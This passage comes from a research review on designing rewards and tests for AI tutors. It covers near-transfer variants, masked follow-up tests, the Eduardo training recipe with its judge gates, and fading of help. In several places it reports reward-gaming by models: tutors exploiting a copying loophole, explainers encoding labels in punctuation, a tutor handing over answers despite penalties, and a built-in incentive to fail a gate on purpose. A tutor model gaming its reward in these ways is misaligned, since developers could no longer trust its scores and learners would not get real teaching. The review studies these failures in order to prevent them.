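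Near-transfer variants are attractive because a model can write them and a program can mark them. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) finds that every stage of building an AI tutor has a gap between what is easy to measure and whether students learn. The choice of test is a good example of this gap.

Barnett and Ceci think estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided, and a single "transfer reward" would have the same problem. Even with two levels for each of their nine dimensions, there are 512 kinds of test, so a designer has to choose the ones that resemble what users will face. For example, a student preparing for a written exam needs to use a method on paper weeks later, but may not need to apply it in a different subject.

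### Who chooses the test

An assistant shouldn't choose its own variants, since training would then reward it for picking easy ones. Macina and colleagues had a separate model write the variants before training began and kept them hidden from the tutor. A typical training run used 16 problems at each of 100 steps, so it covered at most 1,600 of the 8,238 available, and the tutor had little chance to memorise particular variants.

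Even if a tutor never sees the test, it could still adapt to the kind of change the test contains. If the numbers always change and the structure never does, a tutor that teaches the rule about constants without explaining it gets as much reward as one that explains it. The designer therefore needs to vary the kind of change as well as the numbers, and to hide the choice from the tutor until the conversation is over.

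A tutor can reasonably know the syllabus, for example that a student will need fractions next month, and teach with that in mind. It shouldn't know the exact test question, because it could then coach the student for that question. Teachers and examiners are well placed to choose the range of variants. For a general-purpose assistant, the user may be a better judge, since someone who has opted into learning can often say what they will need to do alone.

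### A classroom trial with later topics

Few studies have tested school students in this way. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers, with mixed effects once students worked without AI. Stanford SCALE's update of that review (2026), under the same title, raises the number of causal studies to 52.

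In one trial, the later problems came from the ordinary sequence of a mathematics course. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching. For seven weeks, 91 students received a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 got a live chat instead, which the platform randomly assigned to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by one. Students in the chat group couldn't see which tutor they had.

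After getting help, students retried the same question. If they missed it again, they had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The researchers also looked at how students did on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one. The table gives estimated success rates, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Help received | Same question again | Any later question in the unit | First question of next topic |
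|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hint by about 26 points on a retry of the same question, but by 4.6 points on the next topic (95% interval −0.7 to +9.7). Some drop is expected, since the next topic also requires things the chat didn't cover. Still, a developer who looked only at the retry would have greatly overestimated how much the chat helped with later work.

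Students did 5.5 points better on the next topic after tutoring by supervised LearnLM than after tutoring by humans, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. This is encouraging, but the probability is probably a little too high, because the comparison uses 328 LearnLM sessions and 376 human ones from at most 74 students, and the description of the statistical model mentions no adjustment for several answers from the same student.

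The researchers also counted only students who reached the next unit on the same day. Students did so after about 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, says in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) that conversations with supervised LearnLM were longer on average. If the longer conversations left slower students without time to reach the next unit, the LearnLM students who were counted would have been somewhat stronger.

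Groot also says the platform has data on which topics students will cover over the next 20 weeks. But the prompt published with the trial contains only the current question, the student's mistake and a prediction of how well the student will do. It doesn't include the next unit's question, so LearnLM had no obvious way to coach students for the test.

It is hard to say what LearnLM would have achieved alone, because the 17 supervising tutors, all qualified teachers, could change or replace any message before the student saw it. They sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found factual errors in only five. Of the drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, often because LearnLM kept prompting for explanations after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Without those edits, more students might have given up, or the extra questions might have taught them more. Some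 tutors also said they had learned from LearnLM's questions, which may have improved their own sessions and narrowed the difference.

### Variants outside mathematics

The LearnLM team point out that mathematics gave their tutor precise questions, a limited set of wrong answers and tested explanations for each. Programming has some of the same advantages. If an assistant helps someone fix a loop that stops one item too early, a near-transfer variant would put the same fault in a different program, and the rule "add one to the limit" would fix both. A variant with a changed structure would have a loop that runs one item too far, where the rule would make the error worse. The designer can check that each faulty program fails a set of hidden tests and that a corrected version passes, then use the same tests to score the user's repair.

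Testing form-filling needs more care, since a mistake on a real tax return can cost the user money. The test could use returns for fictional people. After the assistant helps a freelancer with their own return, its developer could ask the freelancer to complete one for a freelancer with different earnings, and then one for a freelancer who also has a salaried job and must fill in another part of the form. A program that applies the official rules can mark both.

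Variants are harder to build for essays or difficult conversations with a colleague. Two good answers may have little in common, so the designer can't check whether a variant is sound by having it solved blind and comparing answers. The designer would also need people or another model to grade the user's work, and would have to decide in advance what counts as doing it well.

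## Testing users with the help removed

If the assistant's worked solution is still on the screen, a user can solve a new problem by following it line by line and changing the numbers. So a developer has to choose what the user may consult during the follow-up test, as well as which problem to set.

### Degrees of "unaided"

A test can be unaided to different degrees, depending on what the developer takes away.

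| Removed | Still available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New replies from the assistant | The whole earlier conversation | The retest of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues |
| Also the assistant's earlier words | The user's own words and notes, other tools | An open-notes test |
| Also the user's notes | Other tools, such as a calculator or a search engine | An exam that allows calculators |
| Also other tools | The user's memory, pen and paper | The closed-book exam in the Turkish trial |

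In the first row, the assistant has stopped replying, but the learner can still copy from its explanation, so the test isn't fully unaided. The second row is a masked test, which hides the assistant's words but leaves the learner's own visible.

The right test depends on what help the user will normally have. Programmers normally have documentation and a search engine at work, so a test that forbids both would penalise an assistant for not making people memorise function names. A pupil preparing for a closed-book exam should be tested without either. A developer should probably exclude other AI systems even from an otherwise open test, because a user who can paste the problem into a second chatbot will get that chatbot's score.

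### Notes the user wrote

Whether users should be allowed their own notes during the test is harder to decide. Someone who can solve a new problem with a page of their own handwritten notes can, in an ordinary sense, solve it, but notes can contain things the writer never learned.

Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, had 40 students type out lists of words as they appeared on a screen. During the memory tests for the first two lists, of 20 words each, the students could look at what they had typed, and they got almost every word right. The third list had 48 words, and nobody could see it during the test. Half the students knew in advance that they wouldn't have the list. The other half expected to have it as before, and they remembered less of both the individual words and the categories they belonged to. Typing something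 out is therefore poor evidence of knowing it, at least for word lists. People probably remember more when they work out a method and write it down in their own words.

People's expectations seem to matter as much as what they write. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* cites an experiment in which people spent significantly less time studying word lists that they expected to have at the test. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, relying on an external store harmed memory less when participants knew a memory test was coming. If a developer announces a closed-notes test, users may therefore learn more, and the score will then overstate how much users learn when they don't expect a test.

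Taking notes can also help people learn. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues asked pupils aged 14 and 15 in England to study two history passages. Each pupil used only a chatbot for one passage and, for the other, took notes either with or without the chatbot. Three days later, the 344 pupils in the analysis understood and remembered significantly more of the passages on which they had taken notes, whether or not they had also used the chatbot. Most preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped more.

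In the same study, the researchers checked for copying by calculating what share of the three-word sequences in a pupil's notes also appeared in the chatbot's output. A developer could use this method to remove copied passages before a masked test. It would miss close paraphrases, and it would flag some common algebra phrases, such as "from both sides", even when the pupil hadn't copied them.

On balance, the test should allow notes if users wrote them themselves, will have them later, and must apply them to a new problem. Even then, it is worth testing some users without notes. An open-notes test alone can't distinguish users who solve 80% of variants with their notes and 35% without them from users who solve 80% either way.

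### Explanations that disappear before the test

Researchers who wanted to know whether explanations of AI models were any good had a similar problem some years earlier. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used a "teacher" model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and a "student" model that learned to predict the teacher's labels. An explanation consisted of the words in a review that had supposedly mattered most to the teacher. The student could see these highlighted words during training but not during the test. The value of the explanations is

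$$A(\text{trained with explanations}) - A(\text{trained without})$$

where A is the share of new reviews on which the student's label matches the teacher's. Because it subtracts the result of an untaught comparison student, this is a form of added success.

Students had to be tested without the highlighting because it could give away the label. For example, an "explanation" could mark the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A student who saw these marks during the test could get every label right, even though they are unrelated to why the teacher chose it. Pruthi and colleagues tried a version of this trick, marking the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones. After 1,000 training reviews, one student matched the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student with no explanations and 93.9%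 with the best genuine ones. A weaker type of student gained from the trick in one comparison (77.4% against 71.1%), but highlighting random words helped it nearly as much.

Another loophole was that a teacher model could in principle pass all its internal numbers to the student as its "explanation", and the student would then copy the teacher perfectly. The researchers closed this loophole by allowing only forms of explanation that people can read and by using students built differently from the teacher.

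They also tried the test on thirty crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with highlighted words and then guessed the model's label for 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen highlights from the method that worked best for model students were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for a second method and 75% for random highlighting. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with about ten people per group the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points to the mismatch between the human and automated results, and notes that the automated test was never meant to reproduce a study with people.

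Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, went from measuring explanations to training them. Their method has two levels. At the inner level, a student trains with the current explanations. At the outer level, the explainer changes so that the trained student does better on new examples without them:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),\, T(x)\big)\right]$$

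Here φ is the explainer's settings, and θ*(φ) is the student trained with its explanations. The loss L measures how far the student's prediction S is from the teacher's output T on a new input x. This objective already rewards later independent success, but the learner is a small model and its task is to imitate another model.

On film reviews, with 500 training examples, students given the learned explanations matched the teacher 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for students given none and 84.8% for those given the best fixed method. The advantage was smaller on images, where with the largest training set it was less than one point over no explanations. Fernandes and colleagues also report that an earlier method by Treviso and Martins, which optimised explanations that stayed visible during the test, sometimes learned to select punctuation marks or common words as a code for the label.

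In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a language model explained some examples in ordinary sentences to a weaker model, whose accuracy on new, unexplained examples rose from 55% to 61.6%. The weaker model could still see the earlier explanations, however, so the test withheld only explanations of the new examples.

The two-level method requires calculating how a small change in an explanation would alter the student's next training step, and therefore its test error. Nobody can do that calculation for a person, and it is impractical for a conversation in words. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this calculation, only a score at the end.

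### A learner left with its own words

Macina and colleagues call their training recipe Eduardo. It combines the near-transfer variants and normalized gain described earlier with a masked test. One training session goes as follows:

1. The tutor receives a mathematics problem but not its solution, which it has to work out for itself.
2. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives its first thoughts on the problem. The two models then talk until the tutor ends the conversation or has used its 11 turns.
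3. A program replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)" and leaves the learner's messages as they are.
4. With this masked transcript in view, the learner attempts the variant 16 times. The share of correct attempts is p_after.
5. A separate judge model reads the original conversation and decides whether it passes two gates.
6. A formula turns the gain and the judge's decisions into one reward.

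The program samples the learner's replies with some randomness, so they vary, and 16 attempts give more information than one. The researchers don't tell the learner to act confused, so its mistakes are the model's own. They do tell it in the prompt that it will face a test and should cooperate with the teacher, which makes it more willing than many students.

The learner is also frozen, meaning that its internal numbers never change, so anything it "learns" has to be in the transcript. If the test hid the learner's own messages too, the learner's gain would be zero apart from chance. Eduardo therefore has to count its notes as new ability, because it can't gain any other kind.

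With the mask, the tutor can raise the score only by getting the learner to write something the learner can reuse on the variant. Even a perfect explanation doesn't raise the score if the learner just replies "OK, thanks". The mask doesn't fully prevent copying, because a learner can repeat the tutor's words in its own message. Some tutors exploited this during development.

### Two gates

The judge, a model called Qwen3.6-27B, evaluates each gate three times, and the majority verdict decides. It receives the same conversation as the learner, along with the problem and the correct answer.

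A conversation fails the handover gate if the tutor states the final answer before the learner does, even inside a question. It also fails if the tutor lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic, or names the key method before the learner has tried anything. The tutor may ask guiding questions, name a method after the learner has made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example. To fail a conversation, the judge must quote the offending message.

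The correctness gate fails a conversation if the tutor says something false, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one, or leaves a mistake uncorrected at the end. It also fails conversations for some things that aren't strictly errors, such as garbled output, dictating sentences for the learner to repeat, and never engaging with the problem. The strength of a hint doesn't affect the result.

Each gate is all-or-nothing, so one slip in a long, otherwise excellent session is penalized as heavily as giving the answer in the first message. If a tutor had a 5% chance of slipping in each turn, it would fail about 40% of ten-turn conversations. This creates some pressure to keep conversations short, although a stuck learner may need a long one.

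### One session through the formula

The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

where Δ is the normalized gain (or the plain difference, if the learner got worse) and γ is an efficiency discount between 0 and 1. The discount penalises long messages. A turn of t tokens with a budget of B counts in full up to the budget. Beyond it, the turn counts at the rate

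$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t - B}{B}\right)^2}$$

The tutor has a budget of 150 tokens for text the learner sees and 512 for private reasoning, which neither the learner nor the judge sees. The program averages d over all the tutor's tokens of each kind, and γ is the product of the two averages.

Suppose a learner solved the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the session and in 10 of 16 afterwards. Then p_before is 0.25, p_after is 0.625 and Δ is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. The tutor wrote three messages of 60, 90 and 300 tokens. The last was twice the 150-token budget, so d is 0.5 for that message, and the average d over the 450 tokens is (60 + 90 + 150)/450, or about 0.67. If the private reasoning stayed within budget, γ is also about 0.67 and the reward is about 0.33. The tutor would have earned the full 0.5 if it had kept the last message to 150 tokens, provided the learner still gained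 as much.

Averaging over tokens rather than messages makes the discount harder to avoid. If the tutor added seven messages of ten tokens each, the average over messages would rise from 0.83 to 0.95, but the average over tokens would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71.

If the tutor had given away the answer and the judge had noticed, the reward would have been −0.2 regardless of the test score. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtracted their penalty from the learner's score, so giving away the answer could still be the better choice on hard problems. In Eduardo, the −0.2 replaces the gain, so teaching is the better choice even on a hard problem where it yields an average of only 0.05. This improvement let Macina and colleagues use the same settings for every size of model.

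The formula gives an honest tutor a reward of −0.31 when a learner drops from 11 correct attempts to 6, which is lower than the reward for handing over the answer. Such drops are probably uncommon, but on easier variants they give the tutor a small incentive to fail a gate on purpose.

### Results from 4 to 27 billion parameters

The researchers trained tutors from four Qwen models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the untrained model and the one after it is for the trained tutor. They measured gain and handover on 494 new problems, with the same simulated learner but a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns use conversations led by human teachers, taken from MathDial, where a language model played the student, and Eedi, where the students were real. Halfway through each conversation,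 the tutor wrote the next message, and a scoring model compared it with the human teacher's.

| Size | Gain on variants | Handover | Beat human teacher's message (MathDial) | Beat human teacher's message (Eedi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.10* → 0.25 | 17%* → 31% | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| 9B | 0.22* → 0.25 | 23%* → 25% | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
| 14B | 0.19* → 0.21 | 98%* → 32% | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
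| 27B | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The starred figures are unreliable because the untrained models often spent so long on private reasoning that the learner received an empty message or the conversation broke off. For the smallest model, 70% of messages were empty. An empty message can't contain a solution, so the rise from 17% to 31% doesn't show that training made the model more likely to hand one over. Part of the large improvement in the two smallest models probably came from learning to finish their messages.

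The 27B model gives the cleanest comparison. Its gain, which it was trained to increase, rose modestly from 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.25) to 0.29 (0.25 to 0.32), and its handover rate didn't change. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had never trained with this learner, reached 0.24.

The 27B tutor's teaching changed more than its score did. On TutorMoments, a benchmark that continues real tutoring sessions with a different simulated student, the share of the tutor's moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although no part of the reward refers to them. Prompts to work independently disappeared. A judge model scored the tutor's scaffolding, or support fitted to the student's need, at 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model.

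Prompting also produced much of this improvement. When the researchers gave the untrained 27B model the benchmark's marking criteria, its scaffolding score rose to 0.90. Its rigour score reached 0.60, above the trained tutor's 0.44 without the criteria. With the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the trained tutor on scaffolding and scored higher on rigour, at 0.92 to 0.67. Training did make good tutoring the default, and it cut the model's private reasoning from about 970 tokens per turn to about 155.

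### Taking away one condition at a time

To find out which parts of the training method mattered, Macina and colleagues trained the 4B model three more times, leaving out one part each time. One version had no gates, another tested the learner on the practised problem instead of a variant, and a third left the tutor's words visible during the training test. They then evaluated all four tutors with the same final test, which used variants and masked the tutor's words.

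| Training | Gain on variants | Handover | Beat human teacher's message (MathDial) | Beat human teacher's message (Eedi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| No variants | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| No mask | 0.24* | 13%* | 65% | 59% |

The gains are practically the same, with 95% intervals of about ±0.04, but the tutor without gates gave away the solution about twice as often. Its learners did as well as the others on a test that hid everything the tutor had said.

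The researchers conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned", because of how the algorithm compares attempts. Eduardo uses a variant of GRPO in which the tutor has 16 conversations about the same problem. If the tutor hands over the answer in ten and not in the other six, and both groups earn 0.24 on average, neither group has an advantage over the other. The mask removes the incentive to make handover more common, but the update doesn't make it rarer. A good enough test is therefore not sufficient to remove the behavior, and neither was the tutor's prompt, which told it never to state the answer first.

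It is less certain whether the ungated tutor learned to hand over solutions during training or already tended to, because the empty messages make it unclear how often the untrained 4B model would have done so. The untrained 14B model handed over solutions in 98% of conversations, which makes an existing tendency plausible. The ungated version also lacked both gates. The absence of the handover gate presumably explains most of the difference, but the correctness gate forbids dictation, so its absence may have contributed.

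The gates did not eliminate handover either. With the full recipe, the 4B tutor still gave away 31% of solutions, even though each one should have lowered its reward by 0.2 in training. The training judge may have been more lenient than the one in the final test, or the tutor may have needed more training.

The version without variants kept its gates and still reached 47%, which is puzzling. A likely reason is that a learner repeating the practised problem only needs the answer to be somewhere in its own messages, so a tutor gains by getting it there without the judge detecting it. But this version's gain on the practised problem was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the full recipe, so the incentive can't have been very large.

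The evidence for the mask is the weakest of the three. In the tutor trained without it, 27% of messages were empty and 40% of conversations broke off early, so neither its handover rate nor its gain is reliable. Its handover rate was the lowest, which would otherwise count against masking. This tutor also did worse against human teachers, though the overlong reasoning could explain that too. The logic of masking is sound, and the film-review experiments show how easily visible help can leak an answer, but this ablation doesn't show that masking makes a better tutor.

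All of these comparisons rest on one training run per version and one model size. The intervals reflect the choice of test problems, not how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the same tutor. Macina and colleagues say the ablation identifies which behaviour each condition affects, but doesn't establish that each condition is necessary. They also suggest the learner levels off at a gain of about 0.24 however the tutor teaches. That may hold for the 4B tutors, but the same learner gained 0.29 with the 27B tutor.

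No published test has yet studied people learning from an Eduardo tutor, and a masked test would work differently with people. Hiding the tutor's messages removes them completely for a frozen model, but a person may remember a clear explanation for weeks without writing it down. The frozen model can also reread everything it wrote, while a person without notes has to recall it. A tutor trained with Eduardo may therefore explain too little for people and rely too much on getting them to write things down.

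## Schedules that withdraw help step by step

The tests described so far remove all help at once, at the end of a session. Teachers often withdraw help more gradually, which is called fading. They might work through one problem with a pupil, give only hints on the next, and leave the pupil to try a third alone. A developer can build fading into the reward by letting one episode cover several tasks.

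### A reward over several tasks

Let an episode contain K tasks, with less help allowed on each. If s_k is the user's success on task k and w_k is the weight of that task, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

When the last task allows no help, it serves as a follow-up test. Putting all the weight on that task gives the reward described in earlier sections, which is for later independent success. Other weightings also reward work the user completes along the way. The tasks should be near-transfer variants of one another.

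In this invented example, one assistant gives recipes and another teaches. The first three columns are success rates and the last two are rewards.

| Assistant | Full help | Hints only | No help | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-giver | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Teacher | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The teacher wins when all tasks have equal weight, but the recipe-giver wins if the weights shrink enough over the episode. The recipe-giver's lead is 0.3w₁ − 0.5w₃, so it wins when the first task's weight is more than five thirds of the last task's. The middle task makes no difference because the two assistants tie on it.

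A developer could choose such weights by accident. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Here, that would give the tasks relative weights of 1, γ and γ², and the recipe-giver would win if γ were below about 0.77. With ten tasks and a tie on the middle eight, it would win even at a γ of 0.9, because the last task would count only 39% as much as the first.

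The weights don't settle how quickly help should disappear. There are at least four ways to decide that.

| Schedule | Help on the next task |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Whatever the developer set in advance |
| Performance-dependent | More after a failure, less after a success |
| Priced | Any amount, but each unit lowers the reward |
| Random | Available or not, by chance |

### Waiting until the learner is ready

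A fixed schedule is easy to run, and the assistant can't influence it, but it withdraws help at the same pace for everyone. A user who is ready to work alone on the first task gets unnecessary help, and one who still can't start by the third task fails it.

A performance-dependent schedule avoids this by responding to each learner. *AutoScaffold* (2026) uses one to train a small language model on mathematics problems, where the hint is the opening part of a solution. The method shortens the hint slowly for problems the model solves in more than half its attempts, and faster for problems it always solves. In one block of 2,560 problems, 731 gave no learning signal because the model always failed 575 of them and always solved the other 156. The method also tracks the model's success without hints on 200 other problems, to check that the model isn't becoming dependent on hints.

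When the learner is a person, the schedule needs a record of what they did before each piece of help, because a low score can follow from too much help as well as from too little. The benchmark *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) includes a constructed case in which two learners, Avery and Blair, attempt the same six-step procedure. Avery fails the two hardest steps and gets almost no help with them. Blair succeeds at every step before any help arrives, but the tutor keeps giving nearly full help. A week later, Avery scores 5 out of 6 and Blair scores 3. Someone who saw only those scores would give Blair more help, though Blair probably needs less help and more practice alone.

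A reward that counts assisted successes can also favor an assistant that keeps its users dependent. If help fades only after the user succeeds alone, the recipe-giver above can go on giving full help and keep a success rate of 1.0 on every task, while the teacher's users become independent and succeed 70% of the time. To prevent this, every episode should end with an unaided task, whether or not the user seems ready, and that task should carry enough weight to offset the recipe-giver's advantage on assisted tasks.

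### A programming tutor that steps back

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a performance-dependent tutor for short Python tasks. They used prompts and hand-written rules with an existing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and did no reward training. Each task depends on a few decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on one, or asks the tutor to write the code, the tutor goes through up to four stages:

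1. It names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer.
2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It reasons through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the reasoning.
4. It settles that one decision itself, explains the choice and moves on.

As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the first stage. The researchers compared this tutor with one that only asked questions and with an unrestricted assistant. Each of the 131 adults in the analysis used all three, one per task, in varying orders.

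The tutor that stepped back gave away the full answer in 6.1% of sessions, compared with 16.0% for the question-only tutor. It also caused less frustration (2.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.73), though the unrestricted assistant caused the least (2.02).

For these two tutors, the surrender figures count only how often a safety rule released the answer because the learner had given up or been stuck too long. The tutor that stepped back could also do the learner's work in other ways. It placed its own code or text in the learner's workspace in 48.1% of sessions, compared with 9.2% for the question-only tutor and 23.7% for the unrestricted assistant. It also wrote 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about as many as the unrestricted assistant's 0.84. The 1 in 16 figure is therefore better evidence that few learners gave up than that they did most of the work themselves.

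The study also examined when it is safe to reduce help. The tutor stepped back 515 times, but only 282 of those followed an answer to its question. In many of the others, the learner had fixed the plan or the program without replying. Hou and colleagues then measured the share of decisions still open when the tutor stepped back that it later had to settle itself. This share was 30.3% when the learner had explained a decision in full, 25.9% when they had pasted in their work, and 65.0% when they had written about some other decision, though the last figure is based on only 20 open decisions. Across all replies that missed the point, the share was 40.3%, compared with 28.8% for those that addressed it. So a reply about the wrong thing, even a long and thoughtful one, seems a poor reason to withdraw help.

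The study does not show whether any of the tutors taught people to program, because nobody took a test without one. The analysis also includes only people who completed all three tasks. Learners rated their ability to do the task alone slightly higher after using the tutor that withdrew help (3.33, against 3.15 and 3.13 for the others), but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

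### Less help where there is most to learn

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested people without help in a driving simulator. Their system splits control of the steering, throttle and brake between the driver and an expert controller. An assistance level α, between 0 and 1, sets the expert controller's share.

The system estimates how much a driver could learn in each situation s, such as the approach to a sharp bend at a given speed. Its estimate φ(s) is the difference between the expected score with and without help, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

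$$\phi(s) \propto \mathbb{E}[\text{score from } s \text{ with help}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score from } s \text{ without help}]$$

A situation that the driver has mastered gets a low value, and so does one that is hopeless even with help. In outline, the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It lowers the assistance level from α to α′ = α(1 − φ(s)). With α at 0.8, a φ of 0.75 leaves α′ at 0.2.
2. It generates several short continuations from the current situation.
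3. It scores each one by a weighted sum of its average φ and its task reward.
4. It takes the first action of the best continuation, which nudges the driver towards situations with more to learn.

The algorithm can re-estimate φ as the driver improves. Once the driver has mastered a bend, φ falls there and the assistance goes back up. The rule gives people room to learn at the right moments, but it doesn't lead them to work without help, which is what fading should do.

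Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft in a simple game. After training, these students landed better on their own than students trained with any of three other forms of assistance or with none, and they crashed less during practice than students without help.

Sixty people, mostly university students, then took part in two driving studies of 30 each. In both, people drove alone, practised, and drove alone again. One group practised with the new method, another with ordinary blended control at a constant α of 0.8, and the third without help.

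In the racing study, lap times improved about five times as much after practice with the new method as after blended control. But people who practised without help improved their lap times significantly more still, and everyone had been asked to minimise lap time. The new method beat unaided practice on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving. It also led to fewer than half as many collisions during practice.

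The other study used parallel parking. The clearest gains came when the car started at an angle people hadn't seen in their first attempts. In that case, they improved more than seven times as much as the blended-control group, though a ratio like this can be large simply because the other group hardly improved. People again had fewer collisions than those who practised alone, but blended control was safer than either.

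These results are tentative because each condition had about ten people, but they come from real people driving unaided. They suggest that reducing help at the right moments teaches more than keeping it constant. The evidence that it teaches more than practising alone is mixed, and its main advantage over solo practice may be safety. The researchers set φ using data from earlier novices and kept it fixed throughout each one-hour session, so nobody received help that adapted to their own progress. They leave long-term retention to future work.

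### Charging for each unit of help

A developer can also let the assistant choose how much to help and subtract a penalty for that help from its reward. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out what such a penalty implies when the learner adapts in a known way.

They attached a small robot to the lower leg of healthy people walking on a treadmill. The robot pushed the leg upwards during each step, to imitate an impairment, and people gradually learned to push back. It could also help by pulling the leg down. For each step, the researchers looked for the helping force R that minimises

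$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1} - x_f)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_R}{2} R_{i+1}^2$$

Here x is the height of the step, x_f is the target height, and λ_R is the price of help. Squaring the force makes a lot of help disproportionately expensive. Together with a model of how people adapt from one step to the next, this leads to the update rule

$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i - \beta(e_i)\left[g_R K e_i - c_R (f_H I_i - I_{i+1})\right]$$

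where e is the error in step height, K is the stiffness of the leg and I is the force of the imitation impairment. The constants g_R and c_R depend on the price and on how the person learns. The researchers added the factor β so that the robot would ignore ordinary variation between steps. It is close to 0 for small errors and close to 1 for large ones, so when someone is walking well the rule reduces to

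$$R_{i+1} = f_R R_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad f_R = \frac{f_H}{1 + \lambda_R K^2}$$

The forgetting factor f_R is the share of the help that remains on the next step. People also have a forgetting factor, f_H, the share of their corrective force that they keep from one step to the next when nothing goes wrong. With the study's average values (f_H = 0.76, K = 3.0 and λ_R = 0.1), f_R is 0.40, so three good steps in a row cut the help to about 6% of its original level.

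Any positive penalty on the robot's help makes f_R smaller than f_H, so the robot reduces its help faster than the person reduces their effort. To test whether this matters, Emken and colleagues set f_R to 0.90 for four people. The robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment, which left these people little to learn. Its help was still set to fade, but too slowly.

With the proper setting, the help faded to zero for all ten participants, whereas without β the robot had kept reacting to ordinary variation and its help never reached zero. After the help had faded, the researchers switched off both forces without warning and measured how far people's steps went wrong in the opposite direction, which shows how much they had learned to push back. This after-effect didn't differ significantly from the one after practice without help. With help, people had made smaller errors at the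 start and apparently learned about as much, although ten participants are too few to rule out a modest loss in learning.

Nobody has measured an equivalent of f_H for algebra or programming. If people also put in less effort when an assistant makes the work go smoothly, withdrawing help very slowly could leave them as dependent as never withdrawing it.

Help in a conversation also has no obvious unit. If the developer penalizes help by the word, "x = 8" incurs a smaller penalty than a good hint, which encourages the assistant to give answers. A better unit would be the share of the solution that the assistant supplies, though a person or another model would have to judge that share. The size of the penalty also matters. In the treadmill study's simulations, a low penalty produced a robot that never reduced its help, and a high one allowed large errors.

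### Taking help away at random

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a stronger model and a weaker one write a solution together. At the start of each word, a coin toss determines which model continues. Training changes only the stronger model, using the joint solutions that end in the right answer.

In one experiment, the stronger model had extra training on school mathematics problems and solved 39% of the test problems, compared with 24% for the weaker one. The stronger model had also picked up an unusual notation that repeats each calculation between double angle brackets. The notation appeared in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates, when its accuracy was 33%. With the same training but no partner, the notation stayed at 99% and accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%, so the coin tosses probably weren't the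 main cause of the drop in accuracy.

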